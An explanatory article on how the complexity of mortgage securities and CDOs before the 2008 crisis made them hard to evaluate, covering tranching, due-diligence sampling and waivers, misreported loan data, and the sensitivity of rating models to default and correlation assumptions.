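# Complexity of structured financial products as a barrier to evaluation

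## What structured products are and who had to judge them

A structured financial product is a security that pays its holders from a pool of other debts, under contract rules that pay some holders before others. Banks make these products through securitization, in which they gather loans, such as home mortgages, and sell bonds that are paid from the borrowers' monthly instalments. A lender that sells its loans this way gets its money back at once and can lend it again, while investors can hold a share in thousands of home loans without dealing with homebuyers.

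In the United States the practice grew quickly before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, above all for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit histories. Lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans in 2001 and $600 billion in 2006. Over the same years, subprime bond issuance rose from 46% to 75% of new subprime lending, according to *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008).

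Valuing an ordinary corporate bond mostly means studying one company, but valuing a structured product means judging a large number of loans, guessing how the economy will affect them, and then working out what the product would pay under the contract's rules. Before 2008, most buyers left much of this work to someone else.

### From a loan to a bond

Ashcraft and Schuermann, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed one deal in detail. In the second quarter of 2006, New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender in the country, made 3,949 loans totaling $881 million. New Century was the originator, the firm that deals with the borrower and makes the loan. A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought the loans and acted as arranger, the firm that designs the deal and finds buyers for the bonds. It sold the loans to GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, a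 special-purpose company (legally a trust) that existed only to own them and issue bonds against them. Another firm, Ocwen, collected the borrowers' payments for an annual fee of 0.5% of the balance, about $4.4 million.

The trust separates the loans from the firms that made and sold them. The originator's creditors cannot seize the pool if the originator fails, and bondholders generally cannot recover losses on the loans from the originator or the arranger. The exception is a set of promises about the loans, 26 of them in this deal, such as that no borrower was already behind on payments. An originator that breaks one of these promises generally has to buy the loan back, but this protects bondholders only while the originator has money. New Century filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, less than a year after it made the loans.

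The trust sells bonds in slices called tranches, each with a fixed place in the order in which losses fall. Under the waterfall, the part of the contract that governs payment, the top tranche receives cash first, followed by each tranche below it. Losses start with the bottom tranche and move up.

A pool of $100 million might be split into a junior tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $10 million and a senior tranche of $85 million. If borrowers default and the pool loses $8 million, the junior tranche bears the first $5 million and has nothing left. The middle tranche bears the other $3 million, which is 30% of its value, and the senior tranche loses nothing. In general, if a tranche starts to lose money when pool losses pass *A* and has nothing left when they reach *D*, then for a pool loss of *L* it loses the smaller of *D* − *A* and *L* − *A*, or zero if *L* is below *A*. For the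 middle tranche, *A* is $5 million and *D* is $15 million.

| Loss on the pool ($ million) | Junior tranche (5) | Middle tranche (10) | Senior tranche (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | loses 4 (80%) | whole | whole |
| 8 | loses 5 (100%) | loses 3 (30%) | whole |
| 15 | loses 5 (100%) | loses 10 (100%) | whole |
| 20 | loses 5 (100%) | loses 10 (100%) | loses 5 (about 6%) |

The tranche in the middle column is hard to evaluate. Someone who expects the pool to lose 5 will call it safe, but it is worthless if the pool loses 15. The senior tranche's holder can use a much less precise estimate, as long as losses stay under 15. Bankers call this cushion against losses subordination. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, calculated from deal records that bonds with the top credit rating, AAA, had an average cushion of 23% in subprime deals.

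Real waterfalls are more intricate than this. Many include tests that redirect cash to the senior holders when loans start to go bad, and use the surplus interest borrowers pay as a further cushion. Ashcraft and Schuermann warn that simulations of this surplus can be rather sensitive to the assumptions used.

### The products built on top

The GSAMP bonds were residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), bonds paid from a pool of home loans. In 2006 issuers sold $1.033 trillion of RMBS outside the federal housing agencies such as Fannie Mae, compared with $905 billion through them. Subprime loans backed $449 billion of the non-agency total.

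A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, applies the same slicing to a pool of debts that may themselves be bonds. The CDOs at the centre of the crisis held mainly the lower tranches of RMBS, often those rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating. Few ordinary investors wanted these tranches. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the final report of the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told a conference, "So we created the investor." Rating agencies accepted the bankers' argument that a pool of many BBB bonds was safer than any one of them, and gave most of the new tranches a triple-A rating.

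The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010), estimated that issuance of these CDOs rose from $22 billion in 2003 to $217 billion in 2006. Working from deal files, Cordell and colleagues found $232 billion for 2006, and 727 deals worth $641 billion for 1999 to 2007. There was no agreed list of the deals in this market, and they found it harder to determine which deals belonged to it than to price them.

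A CDO-squared is a CDO whose pool consists of tranches of other CDOs. Cordell and colleagues counted only 48, worth $31 billion, using a cutoff of half the pool, but 628 of the 727 CDOs held at least some tranches of other CDOs.

The remaining two products need no new loans. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named debt defaults. Neither side has to own the debt. A synthetic CDO uses these swaps to take on the risk of named debts without buying them. It passes the fees to its investors and uses their money to pay out when the debts default. Hybrid CDOs mix swaps with real bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted $10 billion of synthetic and hybrid deals in 2004 and $117 billion in 2006, more than half of that year's CDOs. Gathering the bonds for an ordinary CDO of BBB tranches took about nine months, while gathering swaps took three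 to five weeks.

### Who could see what

A series of firms stood between the borrower and the final holder of the risk. The table shows what each firm could see and where its money came from. It mostly follows the accounts by Ashcraft and Schuermann and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

| Party | What it could see | What it earned money from |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | The borrower and the whole loan file | Borrowers' fees, and the profit on selling the loans |
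| Arranger | The loans it bought, the results of its own checks, the design of the deal | Fees on each deal, and any price above face value |
| Due diligence firm | The loan files its client sent for review | Review fees, usually from the arranger |
| Rating agency | Pool data and some private information, with limited checks of its own | A fee from the arranger for each deal |
| Investor | The offering document, the rating and, with effort, data on the loans | Interest on the tranche |
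| Bond insurer | Much the same material as the investor | Premiums for covering losses, mostly on the top tranches |
| Supervisor | The books of the banks in its charge | Nothing from any deal |

Most of the private income in the right-hand column came from making and selling deals. An originator might sell $100 million of loans for $102 million and book the difference long before anyone knew whether the borrowers would pay. Banks typically earned 0.5% to 1.25% of a CDO's size for underwriting it, or $5 million to $12.5 million on a billion-dollar deal. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, told the Commission that judging whether the rating agencies' models rested on sound assumptions "was not what we brought to the table."

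CDOs added another party, the manager, who picked the assets. The news organisation ProPublica reported that managers were legally obliged to act in the CDO's best interest, and that the CDO paid them, not the bank. But their pay was a percentage of the assets, typically about 0.35% a year for a CDO of BBB bonds, so managers had to run more or bigger deals to earn more. Wing Chau, who ran two CDO management firms, told the Commission that he relied on the rating agencies.

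Many investors also relied on ratings. Managers of pension funds and similar money had instructions written in terms of ratings, and their clients compared them with their peers. They looked good if they bought a triple-A mortgage bond that paid more than a triple-A corporate bond. Ashcraft and Schuermann think that the first managers to buy probably did their own research, and that others then made the same purchases without doing any. As fewer buyers checked, arrangers had less reason to check either, until the rating agencies' opinion was the only remaining constraint on lending standards. Ashcraft and Schuermann inferred this from incentives rather than measuring it, though it fits what Chau and Lamont said about their own jobs.

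Bond insurers might have been an exception, since they stood to lose heavily. They had analysed the earlier mortgage securities they insured, but deals with many tranches, and CDOs that bought the lower tranches, displaced that business. Insurers such as AIG, Ambac and MBIA then took on the top tranches of the CDOs, trusting that losses would never reach those tranches. Supervisors warned banks about complex structured transactions but left RMBS and CDOs out of the warning. *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, says they regarded the risks of those products as relatively straightforward and well understood.

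### Four obstacles to evaluation

People who say that nobody could understand these products may mean any of four things, and the remedies have little in common.

Ordinary uncertainty is the simplest case. An evaluator who had read every file in the GSAMP pool would still not have known whether house prices were about to fall in California, which had the homes behind 38% of the pool's loans. A lower price or a larger cushion against losses helps investors bear that risk.

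Opacity means that the evaluator lacks a fact because nobody has supplied it. Every synthetic CDO needs a party on the other side of its swaps who gains if the named debts default, and the bank that arranged the deal often stood between the CDO and that party. In 2010 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff still did not know how much of the betting on default the banks had done on their own account. More analysts would not have helped an investor find out, because only disclosure could have supplied the answer.

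Complexity is different because the evaluator has the information or can get it, but processing it takes more resources than he can or will commit. The average CDO in the study by Cordell and colleagues held 137 assets. If each had been an RMBS with as many loans as the GSAMP deal, the CDO would have rested on about 540,000 mortgages. Cordell and colleagues call the belief that data on the underlying loans were unavailable an enduring myth of the crisis. But using the data required a subscription to Intex, whose software reproduces each deal's waterfall, or to a similar service, and staff who knew how to run the software.

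They argue persuasively that the records existed, but they also accept that the quality of the data fell as lending standards fell. If a borrower's income is false in the record, the evaluator still faces opacity, however good the software.

Money and effort can make complexity more manageable, but they don't help with computational intractability, where no known method solves large versions of a problem in feasible time. The standard example is reversing a multiplication. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from that product takes a search. A computer can do this easily for a number that small. For a number of a thousand digits, no known method would let an ordinary computer finish in any plausible amount of time, although the person who made the number knows its factors.

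*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) describes an imaginary security. Its contract prints a 10,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the printed number's factors. The seller, who chose the factors, can estimate the security's value fairly well, but a buyer can read the whole contract and have no idea what to pay. The paper acknowledges that nobody ever sold such a security. The example is meant to show that a buyer with full disclosure and an unlimited research budget can still be unable to value a security, and the paper argues that something similar can happen with securities much closer to real CDOs.

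Evaluators facing a CDO in 2006 therefore had a series of tasks, each of which depended on the ones before. They had to check that the loans matched their records, then estimate how much the loans would lose and how correlated their defaults would be. They had to trace the losses up through the layers to the tranche on offer, and find out who had chosen the assets and what that person stood to gain. Since the seller knew more than they did, they had to decide how much to spend on these checks. If the seller had many pools to fill, they also had to ask whether the bad loans had ended up in particular pools by chance.

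## Checking the loans: samples, grades and waivers

Before anyone could estimate the losses on a pool, someone had to check whether the loans matched the seller's records. Banks usually hired an outside firm to do this check, known as due diligence, before they bought the loans. Clayton Holdings was the largest such firm in the United States. Vicki Beal, one of its senior vice presidents, described the procedure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in her written *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010).

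### How a review worked

The bank chose which loans Clayton would review, either at random or by picking loans with a worrying feature such as a low credit score (an "adverse sample"). Clayton generally did not know which kind of sample it had received. The bank also set the scope and deadline of the review, and sent a "tape", an electronic file of the originator's data on each loan.

Contract underwriters then reviewed the loan files. They compared the tape with the documents, calculated the borrower's income where the loan required proof of it, and looked for breaches of lending law. They also checked each loan against the originator's underwriting guidelines (the lender's rules on whom to lend to and on what terms) and any stricter limits the client had added.

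At the end of each day, the lead underwriter reported the exceptions, or the points where loans departed from these rules. The seller also saw the exceptions and could try to cure them, usually by supplying a missing document. The client and seller then held a call about the loans that still failed. They might negotiate the price or add promises to the contract. The client could also waive an exception, accepting the loan as it was.

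| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EV-1 | The loan meets the guidelines |
| EV-2 | The loan breaks a guideline but has strengths that make up for it |
| EV-2W | Clayton graded the loan EV-3, and the client waived the exception |
| EV-3 | The loan breaks a guideline and has too little to make up for it |

A loan to a borrower whose debts were too high for his income might still get an EV-2 if he had made a large down payment. Clayton introduced the EV-2W grade during 2005 and 2006, along with a new system for tracking exceptions.

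Beal acknowledged limits to the work. Clayton did not confirm that the documents in a file were authentic, so a forged payslip could pass if it matched the tape. Clayton did not advise clients on which loans to buy, and usually did not learn which ones they had bought. Its reports belonged to the client, and Beal knew of none that had reached investors or rating agencies. Clayton charged a set fee per loan whatever grade it gave, which removed one reason to be lenient, but the client still decided what Clayton reviewed.

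### What Clayton found

HuffPost published the totals from documents that Clayton gave the Commission. Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans and initially failed 255,802 of them, or 28%. Clients waived 100,653 of these failures, or 39%, so they accepted about 11% of all the reviewed loans despite their failing grades. Beal explained at the hearing that some of these loans came with a letter giving the seller 30 days after the sale to fix the problem.

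The rates varied a good deal between clients. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Client | Reviewed loans that failed at first | Failures waived | Waived loans as a share of all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| Morgan Stanley | 37% | 56% | 21% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% | 18% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| All clients | 28% | 39% | 11% |

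Beal told the Commission that Deutsche Bank had set unusually strict limits and had stopped Clayton from grading loans EV-2 for compensating strengths, so that the bank could judge those loans itself. Both decisions increased its failures, and the second would have increased its waivers too, so these figures are not a reliable ranking of the banks.

Clayton held that neither an EV-1 nor an EV-3 grade settled whether a loan was good or bad. Some exceptions were trivial, such as a credit score of 640 where the guidelines required 650, while others were serious, such as an appraisal that did not support the value of the house. The published totals include both kinds, so the 28% is not a forecast of defaults.

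But the same argument casts doubt on the loans that passed. Lenders were loosening their guidelines so fast that meeting them meant less and less. In a May 2006 email, the supervisor of loan reviews at Deutsche Bank wrote that one large lender would approve anyone with "half a pulse", according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank acknowledged as part of a $7.2 billion settlement. The bank trusted the guidelines so little that it had Clayton fail some loans that met them when the borrower seemed unlikely to be able to repay.

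### How large the samples were

The witnesses' figures for sample size look incompatible. Beal's written testimony puts the usual sample at 10% to 20% of a pool. At the hearing, the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, suggested 5% to 10%, and she answered that samples were running at about 10%. According to the finance blog Expected Loss, Keith Johnson, Clayton's president from 2006, told the Commission that samples had fallen to 2% or 3% between 2004 and 2006. He also recalled samples of 50% to 100% in the 1980s.

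Differences between deals account for much of the disagreement, because each client agreed on a different sample with each seller. Deutsche Bank reviewed every loan in a $25 million pool from Sebring, a small lender. It reviewed 28% of a $1 billion pool from Countrywide, one of the country's largest lenders. In another Countrywide deal, where it was selling the bonds but had not bought the loans, it agreed to a sample of only 5%.

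An average of 10% is probably too low. At that rate, Clayton's 911,039 loans would have come from pools holding 9.1 million. HuffPost puts sales of mortgage securities without government backing at nearly $1.7 trillion over the same 18 months. At $223,000 a loan, the average in the GSAMP deal, the entire market would have held about 7.6 million loans, and Clayton worked on only part of it. Beal's written range therefore seems the best guide to a typical review, and the lower figures probably show what a powerful seller could insist on.

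### What removing bad loans does to a pool

Suppose a bank is buying 5,000 loans, of which 28% would fail a review, and sends Clayton a random sample of 500. Of these, 140 fail. The bank waives 55 of the failures and sends the other 85 back to the seller. Nobody reviews the remaining 4,500 loans, which include about 1,260 more that would fail. The bank ends up with 4,915 loans, of which about 1,315, or 26.8%, are defective. The review has lowered the defect rate by little more than one percentage point.

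The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

| Loans reviewed, out of 5,000 | Defective share of the final pool, with 39% of failures waived | Defective share, with no waivers |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (3%) | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| 500 (10%) | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| 1,250 (25%) | 24.8% | 22.6% |
| 2,500 (50%) | 21.3% | 16.3% |
| 5,000 (100%) | 13.2% | 0% |

Most press coverage in 2010 was about the waivers. *Expected Loss* pointed out that they made little difference to the whole pool when the sample was small. A bank that had refused every failing loan in a 10% sample would still have bought a pool that was 25.9% defective.

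A random sample of 500 loans gives a good estimate of the defect rate, but removing the failures found in it does little to lower the rate across the whole pool. With 140 failures, the margin of error is about four percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, so the bank could have been fairly sure that 24% to 32% of the unopened files, or roughly 1,080 to 1,440 loans, would also fail. Guy Cecala, who published the trade newsletter *Inside Mortgage Finance*, told HuffPost that the accepted practice after a bad sample was to keep taking larger ones until the extent of the problem was clear. Angelides suggested to the Clayton witnesses that banks had removed the failures from the sample and done nothing about the other 90% of the loans, and Johnson agreed.

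Angelides estimated that about a million defective loans had survived out of nine million, and Beal accepted the figure. Angelides had taken the 11% of reviewed loans that were defective but not rejected, and applied that rate to all nine million, although nobody had rejected any of the loans that Clayton never saw. On his own assumptions, and if the samples were random, the answer is about 2.4 million. Fixing the errors found in any spot check, including a spot check of work done by AI, leaves the uninspected part as it was.

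The banks' reasons for stopping at the sample were mostly commercial. When Johnson was a Clayton customer in the 1980s, he was buying loans for his own bank to keep, and he wanted to know whether each one was good. By the 2000s, in his view, clients used the reviews mainly to negotiate the price. He insisted that no client had ever looked for bad loans in order to pay less for them. Sellers had more bargaining power for much of the period, he said, because another buyer would take the same pool and ask fewer questions.

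Sellers' terms limited how many loans a buyer could reject. Fremont, a large subprime lender, required buyers to take at least 93% of a pool. Reviewers failed nearly 32% of the sample in some Fremont pools, yet Deutsche Bank kept its rejections below 7% in six of the seven Fremont pools it turned into bonds in 2006. When the bank reviewed all the loans from Sebring, another subprime lender, it rejected 16.5%. The bank's supervisor thought Sebring's loans were not much worse than other subprime lenders' loans, and he explained the difference by saying that "the more you sample the more you reject."

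Johnson said that most clients refused to buy loans with legal defects, because they could be liable for them. They negotiated over loans that broke the credit guidelines, where investors would bear the loss. Beal agreed. These are only two witnesses' recollections, but they suggest that banks could act on a review when they had a reason to.

Clayton also tried to sell its exception data to the rating agencies, meeting S&P and Fitch in 2006 and Moody's in 2007. All three admired the product, but none adopted it at the time. Johnson said this was because an agency using the data would have lost business to its rivals. He thought every prospectus should have carried a short table with the sample's results and margin of error. Regulators took up a similar idea after 2008.

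### When the sample is not random

The arithmetic above depends on a random sample. If the bank picks the 500 loans that look worst on the tape, and 28% of those fail, the rest of the pool should have a lower defect rate. The final pool is 10.3% defective if 10% of the other loans are defective, and 19.4% defective if 20% are. The bank can't tell from the adverse sample which figure is closer to the truth. At most, the 28% is an upper limit on the defect rate, and only if loans with warning signs on the tape are more likely to be defective.

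A deal by the French bank Société Générale offers a rare test of that condition. In 2006 the bank bought a pool of 4,594 loans from the subprime lender Option One, under terms that limited the credit review to 25% of the pool and gave the buyer six weeks. A second Department of Justice *Statement of Facts* records that Clayton reviewed 1,223 of these loans, about 30% of them drawn at random and 70% chosen for their risky features. Clayton failed 472, and Société Générale waived the failing grade on at least 185 of those.

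The final failure rate was 25.3% among the risky-looking loans and 21.7% among the random ones, so choosing loans that looked risky had barely raised the rate. The bank could therefore infer that about a fifth of the 3,371 unopened files, or roughly 700 loans, would also fail. This is probably an underestimate, because the two rates seem to leave out the waived loans. The two rates average about 24%, while Clayton had failed 38.5% of the sample.

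Deutsche Bank mostly used adverse samples for loans it bought itself, so the high failure rates in those samples do not necessarily apply to the loans it did not check. It had less excuse for not checking more loans when it sold bonds backed by another firm's loans, because it drew some or all of those samples at random. In a deal from IndyMac, a California lender, 17 of 74 sampled loans (23%) failed. The supervisor told a trader that the sample was random and that he expected similar problems across the pool, but the bank did not enlarge the sample.

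Sellers could also influence which files a reviewer saw. In the Countrywide deal with the 5% sample, Countrywide handed over data on 3,545 of about 5,980 loans and made only 2,017 of them available for review. Clayton reviewed 360 and failed 215, or 60%. Deutsche Bank then cleared 166 of the failures. A buyer of bonds from this deal would have needed to know how Countrywide chose the 2,017 loans before drawing any conclusion about the others.

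### How a rejected loan could come back

A loan that a bank sent back still belonged to the originator, which could put it in the next pool. If that pool's buyer reviewed a random 10% of the loans, the returned loan had a 90% chance of going unreviewed. To keep a defective loan out of three pools in a row, reviewers would have to draw it all three times. The chance of that is one in a thousand with 10% samples, and only one in eight even with 50% samples.

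The evidence that lenders did this on purpose is thin. Angelides said that the examiner in New Century's bankruptcy and a former compliance officer at Fremont had described the practice. Johnson had heard of a "three strikes" rule, under which a lender offered a loan up to three times before giving up, but he did not claim to have seen it. An adverse sample would also have made the practice harder for loans with low credit scores, which would attract attention each time, but not for loans with inflated appraisals, which make them look safer.

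The evidence that lenders swapped loans after a review is firmer. When Deutsche Bank rejected loans from the $1 billion Countrywide pool, Countrywide offered 293 others in their place, and Deutsche Bank bought 270 of these without opening their files. The supervisor noted that about 30% of the additions had a mortgage payment at least 60 days late in the past year or a credit score under 550.

### What later examinations found

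The Department of Justice's *Deutsche Bank's Credit and Compliance Due Diligence Results* covers 26 of the bank's deals. Added together, the results show that reviewers failed 40% of about 18,000 sampled loans. The bonds included 2,674 failed loans that the bank had waived and only 10 that it had not, so Deutsche Bank did remove the loans it had decided to reject. Prosecutors selected these deals to support their case, so 40% is a poor estimate for the whole market. The results also cover only the loans that the bank chose to review at the time.

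Fresh reviews of the loan files come from court cases. In 2011 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac during the crisis, sued 16 financial institutions over mortgage bonds they had sold to the two companies. Fifteen settled for more than $20 billion in total, according to the appeals court opinion posted by SCOTUSblog (2018). The Japanese bank Nomura went to trial, together with RBS, which had underwritten four of the seven deals in dispute.

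In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc* (2015), the agency built its case much as a careful buyer might have reviewed the loans. One expert re-examined a sample of loans against the guidelines, another tested the appraisals, and a statistician extended their findings to the pools. The defendants called their own experts to challenge each step. Judge Denise Cote ruled for the agency and noted that the defendants had not tried to prove their descriptions of the loans true. According to *Nomura Found Liable in RMBS Trial*, a summary by the law firm Orrick, she found that between 45% and 59% of the sampled loans had material defects and that 27% had inflated appraisals. Nomura and RBS had to buy back the bonds for $806 million.

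Nomura had commissioned its own reviews before selling the bonds. Citing the ruling, emptywheel's *Lessons From The FCIC Final Report In FHFA v. Nomura* reports that Nomura took a non-random sample of 25% to 30% of the loans, and that one of its reviewers failed 38% of the loans it checked. Nomura waived 58% of these failures. The experts at trial found even more defects, though they may have applied a different standard.

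Economists have checked far more loans by comparing the data given to investors with independent records instead of opening loan files. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found false information about the borrower's equity, the part of the home's value not owed to lenders, in 7% to 14% of loans. These loans defaulted at a 70% higher rate than similar loans with accurate records. All the reputable firms in the study had sold securities containing some of them.

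Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for more kinds of misreporting: second mortgages missing from the record, investors posing as owner-occupiers, and overstated appraisals. They found at least one of these in about 48% of loans, and borrowers on those loans were 51% more likely to fall behind on payments. The 48% is less certain than the 7% to 14%, because judging an appraisal means comparing it with an estimate of the house's value, which can also be wrong. But both studies found that the loans they flagged performed worse, which is hard to explain if the flags were only noise.

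*Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2021) gives more reason to distrust the appraisals. For home-purchase loans, 45% of appraisals exactly equalled the purchase price, and hardly any were below it. This may be partly because a low appraisal can stop a sale before anyone makes the loan, which would keep it out of the sample.

Researchers disagree about where the false information entered. Piskorski and colleagues think it was probably late in the chain, after the lender had made the loan. In *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, Yavas and Zhu (2024) found that even among loans that lenders kept, more than 40% of second mortgages were missing from the records, which points to an earlier stage. Griffin and Maturana's work also fits an earlier stage better, because the same lender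 had made both loans in two-thirds of the cases with an unreported second mortgage. A reviewer comparing the tape with the file could catch an error introduced between the two. If the file was wrong, the reviewer would have had to check it against an outside source such as property records, which Clayton did not do in its standard review.

The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a reply to an early version of the study by Piskorski and colleagues, argued that these falsehoods had little or no effect on what investors bought and so were unlikely to have played a significant part in the crisis. That can be true even if the records were as bad as the studies suggest. Kruger and Maturana found that borrowers with high appraisals paid higher interest rates, so lenders seem to have recognized the extra risk and charged for it. But the prices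 of the bonds backed by those loans hardly reflected it.

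## Estimating how likely a tranche is to lose money

An evaluator who trusts the loan records still has to estimate how much the pool is likely to lose. An average loss is enough to value the whole pool but not a single tranche, because whether losses reach a tranche depends on how many loans default together.

Two loans might each have a 10% chance of default and pay nothing if they default. A junior claim on the pair fails if either loan defaults, and a senior claim fails only if both do. If the loans are independent, both default 1% of the time (10% of 10%), so the senior claim is a tenth as likely to fail as either loan. If they always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, so pooling has made it no safer than a single loan, even though the average number of defaults is the same as when the loans are independent.

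Default correlation measures where a pair of loans falls between these extremes. If each loan defaults with probability *p* and both default with probability *q*, the default correlation is (*q* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). It is 0 for independent loans and 1 for loans that always default together. At a correlation of 0.2, the senior claim in the example fails 2.8% of the time.

A bigger pool makes more safe claims possible. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, add a third loan and a third claim to the example. If defaults are independent, the top claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the bottom one 27.1%. Two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the loans. Bankers could make AAA bonds out of risky debts this way, provided the correlation between defaults was low.

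### The one-factor model

A real pool has far too many loans for anyone to list every combination of defaults. By 2005 the rating agencies were using a shortcut called the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each loan *i* has a score made of two parts:

X*ᵢ* = √*r* · M + √(1 − *r*) · Z*ᵢ*

M stands for the state of the economy and is the same for every loan. Z*ᵢ* stands for the borrower's own luck, such as losing a job or falling ill. Both are random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, sets how much M affects the score. A loan defaults if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), which is −1.645 for *p* = 5%. Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

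In a very large pool the borrowers' individual luck averages out, and the share of loans that default depends only on M. The worse the economy, the higher the share. Working out how bad M must be for the share to exceed some level *x* gives the chance that it does:

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − *r*) · Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √*r* )

Suppose a tranche has a 12% cushion, and lenders recover half of what they are owed on each loan that defaults. The tranche then starts to lose money when 24% of the loans default. Suppose also that each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, and that *r* is 20%. Since Φ⁻¹(24%) is −0.706, the top of the fraction is −1.645 + 0.894 × 0.706, or −1.013. Dividing by √0.2, or 0.447, gives −2.27. M falls that low about 1.2% of the time, so the tranche has about a 1.2% chance of losing money.

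| Chance that more than 24% of loans default | *r* = 20% | *r* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 5% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| *p* = 10% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

A 1.2% risk over five years would fit a bond rated around A−, judging by the historical default rates that Coval and colleagues reproduce from the rating agency Fitch. Doubling either input takes the tranche below investment grade.

Higher correlation helps the holder of the bottom tranche and hurts the holder of the top one, because defaults come in fewer, larger waves. With *p* at 5%, the chance that more than 2% of the loans default falls from 67% to 47% as *r* rises from 20% to 40%.

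The formula also shows that once individual luck has averaged out, only a bad economy can cause the senior holder a loss. Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches to insurance against an economic catastrophe. They argue that buyers should have demanded much more interest than on a corporate bond with the same rating, which may fail because of one company's mistakes. A rating covers how likely or how large a loss is, but not whether it would come in a recession, when investors can least afford it.

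### How far a rating moves when the inputs are wrong

Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years and a recovery rate of 50%. The junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche the rest. With the correlation at 20%, the middle tranche lost money in 2.07% of the simulations and the senior tranche in almost none. They then changed one input at a time and rated the tranches again. The table leaves out the pluses and minuses in the ratings.

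| Inputs | Middle tranche | Senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability 5%, correlation 20% | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | B | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | CCC | A |
| Default probability 12.5% | CC | BBB |
| Correlation 40% | BB | A |
| Correlation 60% | B | BBB |
| Correlation 80% | B | BB |

Their correlation seems to be on a different scale from *r*. The copula described above comes close to their starting results only when *r* is about 4%, so their figures can't be compared with the 1.2% example.

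The senior tranche's rating fell a long way, but its value hardly changed. Doubling the default probability cut the expected payoff by 55% for the junior tranche, 8% for the middle one and only 0.01% for the senior one. The rating is sensitive because each grade covers a narrow range of default rates. On Fitch's figures, all ten grades from AAA to BBB− fit between yearly default rates of 0.02% and 0.75%. Coval and colleagues concluded that a senior tranche created by a single round of slicing would lose much of its value only in an economic catastrophe. The same errors do far more damage in a CDO built from other deals' middle tranches.

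### How the agencies made the estimate

Ashcraft and Schuermann describe rating a deal as estimating the range of possible losses on the pool and then simulating the cash that would reach each tranche. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, explain how the two steps fitted together. The agency set a maximum risk for each grade. Fitch's limit for an AAA tranche in a seven-year CDO was 0.08%. Its model then found the level of losses that the pool had only a 0.08% chance of exceeding, say 30%. The bank separately simulated the waterfall under dozens of combinations of interest rates, recoveries and default timing. The tranche passed if it could survive that level of losses in the worst combination, so one that could survive losses of 30.72% would pass. Banks had free copies of the agencies' software, so they usually knew the likely result before they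 asked for a rating.

Until 2005, Moody's used a simpler method for CDOs of asset-backed bonds, which Witt, a former manager in the agency's CDO group, explains in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010). Analysts replaced the real pool with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently, and called this number the diversity score. A pool of 100 bonds might count as ten, each with a 5% chance of default. A senior tranche covering 70% of the pool then fails if more than three of the ten default. The chance of this is about one in 1,000, which was slightly too high for a triple-A rating. If the same pool counts as 20 bonds, the tranche fails only if more than six default, and the chance drops to about one in 30,000.

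The choice between a score of ten and a score of 20 therefore changed the risk about thirtyfold, and that choice depended on the assumed default correlation. For a large pool of similar bonds, the highest possible score is one divided by the default correlation. With a correlation of 14%, even 100 bonds count as only about seven.

Moody's had hardly any defaults to measure these correlations from, so its managers asked the analysts who covered each type of asset how closely related they thought the bonds were. Witt calls the results educated guesses in his written statement, and in an interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission he said that Moody's "made them up". In June 2005 Moody's adopted the copula and estimated new correlations from more data, though most of it came from years of rising house prices. By Witt's account, it then set *r* at 27% for two subprime bonds issued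 a year apart, but at only 4% for a subprime bond and a prime one. The 4% looks especially hard to defend, since a national fall in house prices would hurt both.

The agencies took the other main input, the chance that each mortgage bond would default, from their own ratings of those bonds. According to the Commission, they never examined the underlying mortgages when rating CDOs. Any error in the bond ratings, including one caused by false loan records, therefore carried over into the CDO ratings. Witt got permission to try examining the mortgages for a few deals, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the necessary software.

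### Why the inputs were so poorly known

Collecting data on more loans would not have solved the problem. In the one-factor model, all the loans in a given period share the same common factor, M, so thirty years of records contain only six separate five-year observations of M, however many loans they cover. In the example with a 1.2% risk, there is a 93% chance that none of the six periods would be bad enough to hurt the tranche.

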